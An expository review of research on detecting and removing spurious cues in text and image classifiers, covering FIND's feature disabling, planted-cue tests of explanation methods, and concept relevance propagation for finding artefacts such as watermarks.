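In the Bias in Bios data, the classifiers' errors vary with the gender balance of each occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how much more often a classifier correctly identified an occupation for women than for men, and compared this gap with the share of women in the occupation. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation was 0.82 for their neural network, and 0.74 after they deleted first names, pronouns and titles.

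De-Arteaga and colleagues also proved that such errors compound an existing imbalance. If a classifier recognises a smaller share of the minority gender than of the majority, the minority makes up an even smaller share of the people it correctly identifies. Women are 14.9% of the surgeons in the dataset. The simplest model recognises 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, so women would make up only 11.8% of the surgeons that a recruiter found by relying on it.

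Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested their classifiers on 1,278 biographies. They disabled an average of 11.33 of the 30 features, based on the crowd workers' majority answers.

The bias fell by a third to a half, but the workers had kept most of the features that mixed gender and occupation, such as those for "his surgical expertise". The researchers then asked one annotator to go through all the word clouds again and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained gender words, even if they also contained medical ones.

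| Classifier | Features disabled | Macro F1 | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Crowd's choices | 11.33 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Stricter rule | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |

An FPED of 0.250 corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points between male and female surgeons. Under the stricter rule, this gap was about 12 points. For nurses, the gap fell from about 34 points to less than nine. Both measures were significantly lower under the stricter rule than with the crowd's choices. The crowd and the annotator disabled almost the same number of features, and the classifiers were about equally accurate afterwards, so the further improvement must come from the annotator's choice of features.

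Overall, macro F1 fell by 0.017. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues consider this a small loss for disabling 33% of the features, although 12 of the 30 is 40%. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.4%, which is about 22 more mistakes among the 1,278 test biographies.

The corrected classifiers made more mistakes in total even though the gaps shrank, so they must have made more mistakes about male surgeons, female nurses or both, as long as nearly every biography belongs to just one gender group. Otherwise, the smaller gaps would have meant fewer mistakes about female surgeons and male nurses, and so fewer in total. Part of the improvement in FPED and FNED therefore came from spreading errors more evenly, as one would expect after the classifiers lost a cue that usually gave the right answer for male surgeons and female nurses.

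The groups most affected by the bias are also small. Female surgeons and male nurses make up 11.5% of the surgeons and nurses in Bias in Bios. At that rate, the test set would contain about 78 female surgeons and 69 male nurses, so the classification of one person would change the error rate for their group by more than one percentage point. The reductions are too large for a few people to explain, but their exact size is uncertain.

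### Results for abusive tweets

The second task was to detect abusive language in tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues treated the first two labels as "abusive" and the third as "not abusive". Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on this dataset often classify harmless texts about women as abusive, probably because sexist tweets tend to mention women, which makes words for women more common in tweets labelled "abusive".

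This time, the crowd's choices made the bias worse.

| Classifier | Features disabled | Macro F1 | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Crowd's choices | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Stricter rule | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The increase was mainly in false positives, since the change in FNED was well within the variation between networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had not expected the increase. When they examined the clouds, they found many features that responded to abusive phrases that mention gender, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers had kept these features because the phrases are abusive.

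A made-up three-word filter shows how such a feature can harm innocent texts. In the last row, ReLU turns −0.1 into zero.

| Phrase | First word | "are" | Third word | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "girls are terrible" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| "boys are terrible" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| "girls are great" | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| "boys are great" | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |

Phrases like the first would dominate the cloud. But "girls are great" also activates the feature, while "boys are great" does not. If each unit of the feature adds 0.5 to the score for "abusive", the harmless phrase about girls gains 0.4. If refitting then raises the weight to 0.9, because the classifier has lost other features that it used for the same tweets, the phrase gains 0.72 and more harmless tweets about women are classified as abusive.

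This explanation fits the fall in both measures after the annotator disabled the mixed features, but the researchers did not test it directly. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found a similar effect on the occupation task from Bias in Bios, where standard methods of removing gender from word vectors could make the classifier that used those vectors more biased. They attribute this to the treated vectors giving the remaining gender information "a less noisy channel" to the classifier. A partial correction can thus remove features that had been diluting a biased signal.

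The stricter rule lowered performance more on this task than on the biographies. It disabled 60% of the features and reduced macro F1 by 0.040, and F1 for the abusive class fell from 0.682 to 0.614. Sexist abuse is about gender, so features that detect it will often contain gender words, and the rule removes this useful evidence along with the bias. A surgeon's gender, in contrast, is irrelevant to the work, and features for surgical terms can replace much of what is lost. The rule also reduced bias less on this task, with FPED ending only 0.027 below its original value, about the standard deviation between networks.

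When a feature mixes a valid reason with a spurious cue, the developer can only keep both or disable both. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining FIND with training methods that produce "disentangled" features, which keep different properties of a text separate.

They also ran the tweet classifiers on Wikitoxic, a set of 18,965 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The crowd's choices again increased the bias. The stricter rule reduced FNED, left FPED almost unchanged, and lowered macro F1 by about 1%. These results carry less weight because the original classifiers barely worked on Wikitoxic, with an F1 of 0.179 for abusive comments.

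### Results on shifted data

In the third experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on one source and tested them on others. For the first task, they trained classifiers to separate atheism from Christianity in 20 Newsgroups posts, then tested them on the web pages of the Religion test set. They had removed the posts' headers and footers, so the classifiers could not use header words such as "Posting". But the names of frequent posters were still in the text, and many word clouds for the atheism class showed names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider.

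The crowd's answers led to 14.33 features being disabled on average. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on 20 Newsgroups and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages, so the gap between them shrank from 0.122 to 0.029. Most of the gain on the web pages was in the atheism class, whose F1 rose by about 0.15 from 0.567. This is what we would expect if the disabled features had relied on names, which predict the class in the newsgroups but not elsewhere.

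This result is the clearest success of the three experiments. Unlike with the stricter rule for gender, nobody had to name the cue in advance, and the workers did not know which sites the classifier would later be tested on. One round of judgements was enough, whereas repairing the earlier support vector machine took three rounds of deleting words. The sizes of the two gains cannot be compared, because the support vector machine could use the headers and its researchers measured accuracy instead of macro F1.

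In the second task, classifiers trained on 3,000 reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery had to label reviews of digital music, mixed products and restaurants as positive or negative. The workers' answers led to only six features being disabled. One responded to "my … year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this", which is common in favourable clothing reviews but does not make them favourable.

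| Test reviews | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (same source) | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Digital music | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 |

Macro F1 on the restaurant reviews also rose, from 0.789. The gains on music and mixed products are statistically significant but tiny. With 8,302 music reviews and 100,000 mixed ones, a test can detect differences too small to matter in practice.

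Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues attribute the small gains to the quality of the original features, most of which were already relevant. Yet the original classifiers scored 0.167 lower on music than on clothing, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Some of that difference probably comes from words that matter in music reviews but hardly occur in clothing reviews. Disabling features cannot fix this, because it only removes what a classifier has learned. The network may also have relied on weaker spurious cues that nobody noticed in the word clouds. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

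### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

The first experiment has a control, since the researchers always compared ranks of equal size. The second and third compare the corrected classifiers only with the originals. To show that the human judgements made the difference, the researchers could have disabled the same number of features at random and refitted the output layer. Disabling any 12 features changes the error rates, which could by itself narrow or widen a gap between groups.

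Dixon and colleagues included a control of this kind in their study of toxic comments. They reduced the bias by adding 4,620 harmless texts containing the affected identity terms. For comparison, they trained other classifiers with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia texts added instead. On the template sentences, the chance that a toxic sentence scored higher than a harmless one was 95.2% for the original classifiers, 96.0% with the targeted texts and 94.6% with the random ones. The improvement therefore did not come from simply adding more data. They also trained each version ten times, compared with three in FIND.

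The lack of a random-mask control matters more for some results than others. Random masks would be unlikely to raise macro F1 on the Religion web pages by 0.068, because they would remove terms such as "atheists" as readily as names. For the biographies, the comparison between the crowd and the annotator partly substitutes for the control, since they disabled similar numbers of features with different effects. No such comparison supports the small gains on product reviews. For the tweets, a random mask could have shown whether the crowd's choices caused the increase in FPED or whether disabling any 12 features would have done the same.

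The researchers also devised the stricter rule after seeing the results of the crowd's choices, and they evaluated both on the same test texts. Because there was only one new rule and its effect on the biographies was large, chance is unlikely to explain that effect, but a fair test would apply a rule fixed in advance to new data. A single annotator made all the decisions, so the experiment does not show whether others would agree on which phrases are prominent.

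More importantly, a developer must already know that gender is the problem to use the rule or to instruct the crowd to ignore gender words. The second experiment therefore tests how well FIND corrects a known bias, while the newsgroup task is a better test of whether it can uncover an unknown one. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni published the word clouds from all three experiments, so other researchers can check how visible each cue was.

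The networks were also very small by current standards. Lertvittayakumjorn's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, accordingly describes the framework as one for "simple deep text classifiers". A 30-feature network may have to combine several patterns in one feature more often than a larger network would. A larger network may keep the patterns apart, but people would have far more word clouds to read.

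### The 2021 survey of debugging studies

Of the 15 studies in the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, seven asked people about words or their weights. FIND was the only one that asked about learned features. Eleven of the studies corrected the training data, for example by deleting words or fixing labels, while FIND modifies only the model. Four used simulated users, whose feedback is more reliable than that of real people.

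The experiments only partly support the survey's judgement that FIND works better on obvious faults than on subtle ones. The survey's example of an obvious fault is gender bias in abusive language detection, but the crowd's choices increased that bias and only the stricter rule reduced it. The contrast between the newsgroup posts and the clothing reviews is better evidence. Names are easy to recognise as irrelevant to religion, and disabling them brought a gain about ten times as large as that on music reviews.

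An obvious fault can also be hard to remove. Anyone who reads "these girls are terrible" can see both the abuse and the gender word, but FIND can only keep the whole feature or disable it for every text. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) names FIND as the closest earlier work and contrasts its own approach on this point. Both approaches combine explanations of many predictions into a global one, but the 2022 approach lets developers correct individual examples and whole datasets.

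The clouds are also limited when the data shift. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, describes FIND as working with sets of local explanations, which the method draws from the training texts. A cloud therefore shows which phrases a feature responds to in newsgroup posts, and the same feature might respond to quite different phrases on a web page. The mask still works there, but people judged the feature without seeing those phrases.

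The survey also criticises how researchers in this field test their methods. Many of the faults used in the tests are so obvious that simply editing the texts would remove them. A program that deletes names and punctuation, for instance, would remove much of what misleads classifiers of the newsgroup posts. Most studies compare a model only with its own earlier version or variants of the same method, so it is unclear which kind of explanation or feedback works best. None of the 15 studies measured the total resources needed to produce the explanations, collect the feedback and update the model, and only two used large pretrained language models such as BERT.

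Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call for a standard benchmark that would allow fair comparisons. They also point to a technique from image research, in which researchers plant artificial cues in the training data. The researchers then know exactly which cue an explanation should reveal, and can control how rare or inconspicuous it is.

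## Can explanations of single inputs reveal a cue nobody suspects? Tests of 2020 to 2022

In a planted-cue test, researchers add an artificial cue to the training data, such as a hospital's tag on all the X-rays of one class. They check that the trained classifier relies on the cue, then see whether an explanation reveals it. In these tests, explanations often highlighted a planted cue when the input contained it, but they were much less useful to people who did not know what to look for.

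### Planted backgrounds and random labels

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone. The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 methods with two ideal ones, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The first ideal was based on the network's heatmap for the background without an animal, and the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. The second, stricter ideal put all the relevance on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and two scored below 0.1.

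In one study, 54 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling a dog-breed classifier. With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second classifier's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected that a heatmap that highlighted the animal instead of the background could have been correct. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone.

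They solved this by giving each picture a random label and then adding a cue, such as a watermark, to every picture with one of the two labels. Only the cue then predicts the label, so an accurate network must use it. They trained 100 networks this way on pairs of similar bird species, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. All the relevance should have been inside the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. The best method, a relative of LIME called SHAP, put an average of 69% of the relevance there when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random heatmap.

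### Faulty and clean classifiers in the 2022 study

In both of these studies, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user does not. They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand ("bone age"), grading arthritis in X-rays of the knee, and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each task they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

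They confirmed each classifier's reliance on a cue with a spurious score. They took inputs that lacked the cue and that the classifier did not assign to the cue's class, then added the cue. The score is the share of these inputs that the classifier then assigned to the cue's class. For example, if adding the tag changes the answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 such inputs, the score is 0.90. They called a classifier spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. Below, "faulty" means spurious and "clean" means normal.

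This score shows that the tag can override other evidence, but not that the classifier ignores the bones. Part of Zhou and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag.

The study compared heatmaps in three situations:

| Situation | What the researchers compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The faulty classifier's heatmaps for inputs with the cue, and an ideal heatmap of the cue alone | The heatmap reveals the cue |
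| Unknown cue | The faulty and the clean classifier's heatmaps for inputs without the cue | The heatmap gives no warning |
| False alarm | The clean classifier's heatmaps for inputs with the cue, and the same ideal heatmap | The heatmap wrongly suggests reliance on the cue |

### What the heatmaps revealed

The researchers tested four methods. The gradient measures how strongly each pixel affects the output. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network. These are the SSIM values for bone age with the tag:

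| Method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the four methods reveals the tag to a user who does not know about it. By their own scale, the evidence for this is stronger for some methods than for others. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and values above 0.75 as high. Guided backpropagation, at 0.75, produced almost the same heatmaps for faulty and clean classifiers, so users could hardly have detected the fault from them. On the knee and dog images, its values were only moderate, at 0.66 and 0.64.

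The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks. Their heatmaps for faulty and clean classifiers looked different even without the tag, which in principle could have served as a warning. But two clean classifiers trained from different random starting points also produce somewhat different heatmaps. The study does not report the size of this variation, so it is unclear from its results whether the cue caused the difference. A developer also usually has no clean version of the classifier for comparison.

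The false alarms are a more serious problem. Heatmaps from the clean classifiers highlighted the tag almost as clearly as heatmaps from the faulty ones. For the dogs, the gradient's false-alarm value (0.76) was higher than its known-cue value (0.71). A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot conclude that the classifier relies on it.

The blurred background was hard to find even when the researchers knew about it. Known-cue values for blur ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and methods. Another table in the appendix lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on bone age, so it is uncertain how badly the methods failed.

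### Concept activation vectors and influential training examples

The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. One was testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. It measures how a concept chosen by the user, such as "striped", affects a class such as "zebra":

1. Collect examples of the concept and a set of random pictures.
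2. Run both sets through the network and record the values in one hidden layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate whether a small step in this direction would raise the score for "zebra".
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

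Suppose the layer has two units and the vector is (0.6, 0.8). For one picture, the zebra score rises at a rate of 1 as the first value increases and falls at a rate of 0.5 as the second increases. Moving in the concept's direction therefore changes the score at a rate of 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is positive, so this picture counts. If 80 of 100 pictures count, the TCAV score is 0.8. Random pictures also produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random sets, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

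TCAV is a global explanation because it covers a whole class, but the user has to think of the concept first. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores distinguished faulty from clean classifiers, but the scores for the blur did not. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the classifiers, though this does not show that the scores were the same. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

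A program can generate candidate concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. The researchers also tried this, but the program isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The remaining kind of explanation ranks the training examples by their influence on a prediction, meaning how much the error on that input would change if an example were given more weight in training. For a tagged X-ray, the faulty classifier's top examples included more tagged X-rays. To see this, a user would have to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the examples had in common.

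### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate classifiers of dog breeds on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Clean, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, warning |
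|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV was the only explanation method that led people to reject the faulty classifier conclusively, and it did so only when they had been warned. This result is the study's best evidence for its conclusion because it is based on people's decisions and does not depend on interpreting SSIM values.

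The explanations still had some effect. Unwarned participants gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 with any of the three explanations, compared with 4 when they saw only predictions. With heatmaps or TCAV scores, they also rated it one point below the clean classifier. Among warned participants who saw TCAV scores, both medians were a point lower, so the gap did not widen. The warning may have made these participants more suspicious in general.

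### The reply: can a program find the difference?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that the SSIM measures are hard to interpret and cannot compare different kinds of explanation. In their test, the unknown-cue measure failed to identify a useless explanation, with heatmaps of pure noise scoring 0.996 and artificial heatmaps designed to reveal the cue scoring 0.991.

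This result cannot be applied directly to the 2022 values, because Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM close to zero for random images. SSIM contains constants that push it towards 1 when pixel values are small compared with the assumed range, so different scaling could explain why the two results disagree. The result still confirms that a value such as 0.75 means little without a baseline.

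Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a program. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each type to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty network. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, and guessing gives 0.5.

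The table shows the scores for images without the cue, which matter most when the cue is unknown. Each range covers three cues: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. dSprites and 3dshapes are sets of artificial images.

| Dataset and explanation | Images from the cue's class | Images from other classes |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, heatmaps | 0.84–0.90 | 0.59–0.69 |
| dSprites, influential examples | 0.88–0.94 | 0.71–0.86 |
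| dSprites, extracted concepts | 0.62–0.65 | 0.58–0.65 |
| 3dshapes, heatmaps | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 3dshapes, influential examples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.62–0.84 |
| 3dshapes, extracted concepts | 0.53–0.65 | 0.56–0.64 |

Explanations can thus contain information about a cue that is absent from the input. This does not contradict the user study because, unlike a person, the program learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or clean, and it faced the same cue in training and testing. It also only had to detect that something was wrong, not identify the cue. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often cannot see the differences the program used.

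### Planted words in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted three kinds of cue in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest, one artificial word determined the label. In the second, that word determined the label only if another artificial word was also present. In the third, the order of two artificial words determined the label. The researchers enlarged each dataset by 20% with these altered examples.

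They then checked that the classifiers had learned the cues. On test texts whose labels followed the cue, classifiers trained on data containing the cue were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than chance.

The main measure is precision, the share of the cue's words that an explanation ranks at the top. If a cue has two words and only one is among the explanation's top two, precision is 0.5. The table shows results for BERT and for an LSTM, with ranges over the three datasets.

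| Method and network | Cues of one word | Cues of two words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient size, LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient × input, BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Gradient × input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies, BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The best method for one network was among the worst for the other. Small details also mattered. Averaging the gradient's entries for each word, instead of measuring their overall size, reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. To choose a method this way, a developer must first guess what kind of cue the classifier may have learned.

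Every text in this test contained the cue, so the results correspond to the known-cue situation for images. The protocol does not measure false alarms. Bastings and colleagues also limited it to cues made up of particular words, and doubted that people could infer even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined the false alarms more closely. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their chance of scoring a random dog above a random cat was 92% on similar test pictures but 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

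The heatmaps hardly reflected this. In all three groups, the watermarked area received about twice the picture's average relevance. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. The watermark's role in training, where it either predicted the class or was equally common in both classes, explained only 2% to 3%. Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most relevance.

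Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of the relevance, so their measure cannot show whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". Even so, their result weakens the case for treating a highlighted cue as proof that the classifier relies on it. The earlier finding about the source tag on horse photographs is still sound, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had also cut the tag out and pasted it onto another picture.

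*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around experiments of this kind. An AI agent proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises its proposal if the classifier does not respond as expected. Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with planted cues, which they did not reveal to it. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than descriptions based only on the highest-scoring pictures. The agent found both cues in four of five cases when a model required the two together, but in only one of five when either cue was enough.

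These artificial models had not learned their cues from data. Each combined an object detector with a second program that lowered the score when the planted cue was missing. The agent also did worse on cues that contradicted common associations, such as when an apron detector gave higher scores if the wearer was a man, so it may miss the cues that people are least likely to suspect.

### What follows for feature summaries

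A feature summary draws on the whole training set, so it does not depend on choosing the right input. If a feature responds strongly to the tag, its summary should consist mostly of tagged X-rays.

None of the studies from 2020 to 2022 tested feature summaries, but some of the problems they found could affect summaries too. People might look at a set of blurred pictures without noticing the blur. A summary that uses heatmaps to mark the important part of each picture could highlight a tag that the feature ignores. This is less of a concern for the word clouds in FIND's convolutional networks, where the relevance comes directly from the phrase that produced the feature's value.

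Summaries can also raise false alarms. If every pre-puberty X-ray has a tag, a feature that responds to the shape of young bones will also have a summary full of tags. A developer can find out which features respond to the tag itself by removing it from the images and checking which features' values fall. *UNMASK* makes a similar distinction for whole classifiers, between cues that correlate with a class in the data and the smaller set that the classifier uses.

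A planted-cue test of feature summaries would need some classifiers that rely on the cue, some that don't, and readers who haven't been warned about it. It should measure how often readers disable the features that respond to the cue, and how often they disable legitimate features.

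## Image classifiers: example-based summaries and the removal of artefacts, 2022 to 2026

A feature of an image classifier responds to patterns of pixels, so its summary has to consist of pictures. The reader has to work out what these pictures have in common, whereas a word cloud can summarise a text feature with short phrases that make sense on their own. Since 2022, researchers have found better ways to choose and crop the pictures. They have also refined methods for removing artefacts, which are spurious cues, such as watermarks and borders, that come from how people made or collected the images.

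### A heatmap for each feature

Convolutional image classifiers slide each filter across the picture and record a value at every position, much as convolutional text classifiers do along a sentence. The values from one filter form a channel, which researchers usually treat as one feature.

An ordinary LRP heatmap adds up the relevance that reaches a pixel through all the channels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a northern flicker, a woodpecker whose heatmap highlights the head. The heatmap doesn't show whether the network responded to the colour of the red stripe there, to its shape, or to both. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), passes relevance back only through channels that the user selects:

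*R*ⱼ←ₖ = (*z*ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢₖ) × *δ*ₖ × *R*ₖ

This is the LRP rule with one extra factor, *δ*ₖ, which is 1 if unit *k* belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. In layers where the user selects nothing, *δ*ₖ is 1 for every unit.

Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 5, of which 3 comes through a channel for fur, 1.5 through one for eyes and 0.5 through one for grass. If the user selects the fur channel, concept relevance propagation (CRP) sets the other two amounts to zero and divides the 3 among the pixels. CRP conserves relevance, so the heatmap's values add up to 3, the fur channel's contribution to the score.

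For the northern flicker, CRP located a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel on the head and two "dots" channels on the body. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, even though the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head. Users can also select channels in several layers to see how a feature depends on earlier ones. In a picture of a bee-eater, a channel for animals on branches depended partly on channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

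FIND starts LRP at the feature, whereas CRP starts at the class and passes through the feature. A CRP heatmap therefore shows what the feature contributed to that class. The starting point also affects which pictures belong in a feature's summary.

### Choosing pictures by relevance instead of activation

The usual way to summarise an image feature is activation maximisation, which shows the pictures that give the feature its highest values. A high value does not mean that the feature affected the prediction, because later layers may give it little weight or cancel its effect. Achtibat and colleagues therefore proposed relevance maximisation:

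1. Choose a feature and a class.
2. Use CRP to compute the feature's relevance for that class at every position in every picture.
3. Give each picture a score, either the sum of these relevances or the highest one.
4. Show the pictures with the highest scores, cropped or masked to the parts that the feature's heatmap highlights.

Suppose a channel responds to white lines. Its activation is 9 on a picture of a zebra crossing and 6 on a picture of a safe with white lettering, but its relevance for the class "safe" is 0.1 on the first picture and 2.5 on the second. Activation maximisation would rank the zebra crossing higher, while relevance maximisation for "safe" would rank the picture of the safe higher.

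The difference matters most for features that look alike. The researchers examined four channels that all responded to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs of these channels' relevance for "laptop" were almost reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but mattered for "typewriter keyboard". Someone who saw only where the channels were active might have judged them redundant and disabled some.

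Relevance maximisation needs a separate summary for each class that a feature contributes to, so there is more to read when a feature contributes to many classes. Its ranking of examples also depends on the choice of LRP rule. Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it ranks examples by values that the network computes itself.

### The watermark on pictures of safes

Achtibat and colleagues applied activation maximisation and relevance maximisation to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In one picture of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They ranked the channels of a late layer by their relevance in this band. Activation maximisation suggested that the top channels responded to white strokes. Relevance maximisation showed more precisely that the network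 used them to detect white strokes in written characters.

The researchers then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The channels had helped the network predict "safe", but the prediction did not depend on them, evidently because the network also used other evidence. The test used one picture, so it doesn't show how the network would classify safes in general without these channels.

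They also searched in the other direction, from a channel to the classes that use it. Channel 361 was relevant for "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener" as well as "safe", and pictures in all these classes had similar watermarks, sometimes so faint that people could easily miss them. Summarising features therefore let a developer who started with one suspicious picture find the same fault in classes that nobody had suspected.

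But channel 361 also helped the network recognise the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. Disabling it everywhere would remove this legitimate evidence too, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest a correction for particular classes. FIND's masking matrix **Q** could do this, but only for features just before the output layer. Channel 361 is in an earlier layer, so it has no separate weight for "safe" that a developer could set to zero.

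### A user study with a black border

To test whether people can use these explanations, Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. They showed crowd workers explanations of predictions on pictures with the border and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. There were five groups of 25 workers, and each group saw one kind of explanation. The CRP group saw heatmaps for single features together with example pictures. The other groups saw ordinary heatmaps from LRP, SHAP, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of a picture.

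| Explanation | Correct when the border had an effect | Correct when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. CRP was more accurate than each of the other methods by a statistically significant margin, and Grad-CAM was second-best overall. The right-hand column is particularly informative because heatmaps often highlight a cue that the classifier ignores. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps wrongly blamed the border 47.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% for those who saw CRP's feature summaries.

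The reported margins of error are probably too narrow. They match a calculation that treats all 175 answers as independent, but each participant gave seven answers, and one person's answers tend to be similar. The differences between the methods are still large.

The study's main limitation is that participants knew which artefact to look for, so it does not test whether people would discover the border by themselves. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it in future work. Participants' impressions were a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. They reported the most confidence with integrated gradients, which gave results close to guessing, and rated CRP lowest for clarity. The extra pictures took more time and attention, which would matter more in a classifier with hundreds of features.

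### Finding an artefact and estimating its direction

For artefacts that affect many channels at once, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) looks for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of all the values in a layer. This approach is called class artifact compensation (ClArC).

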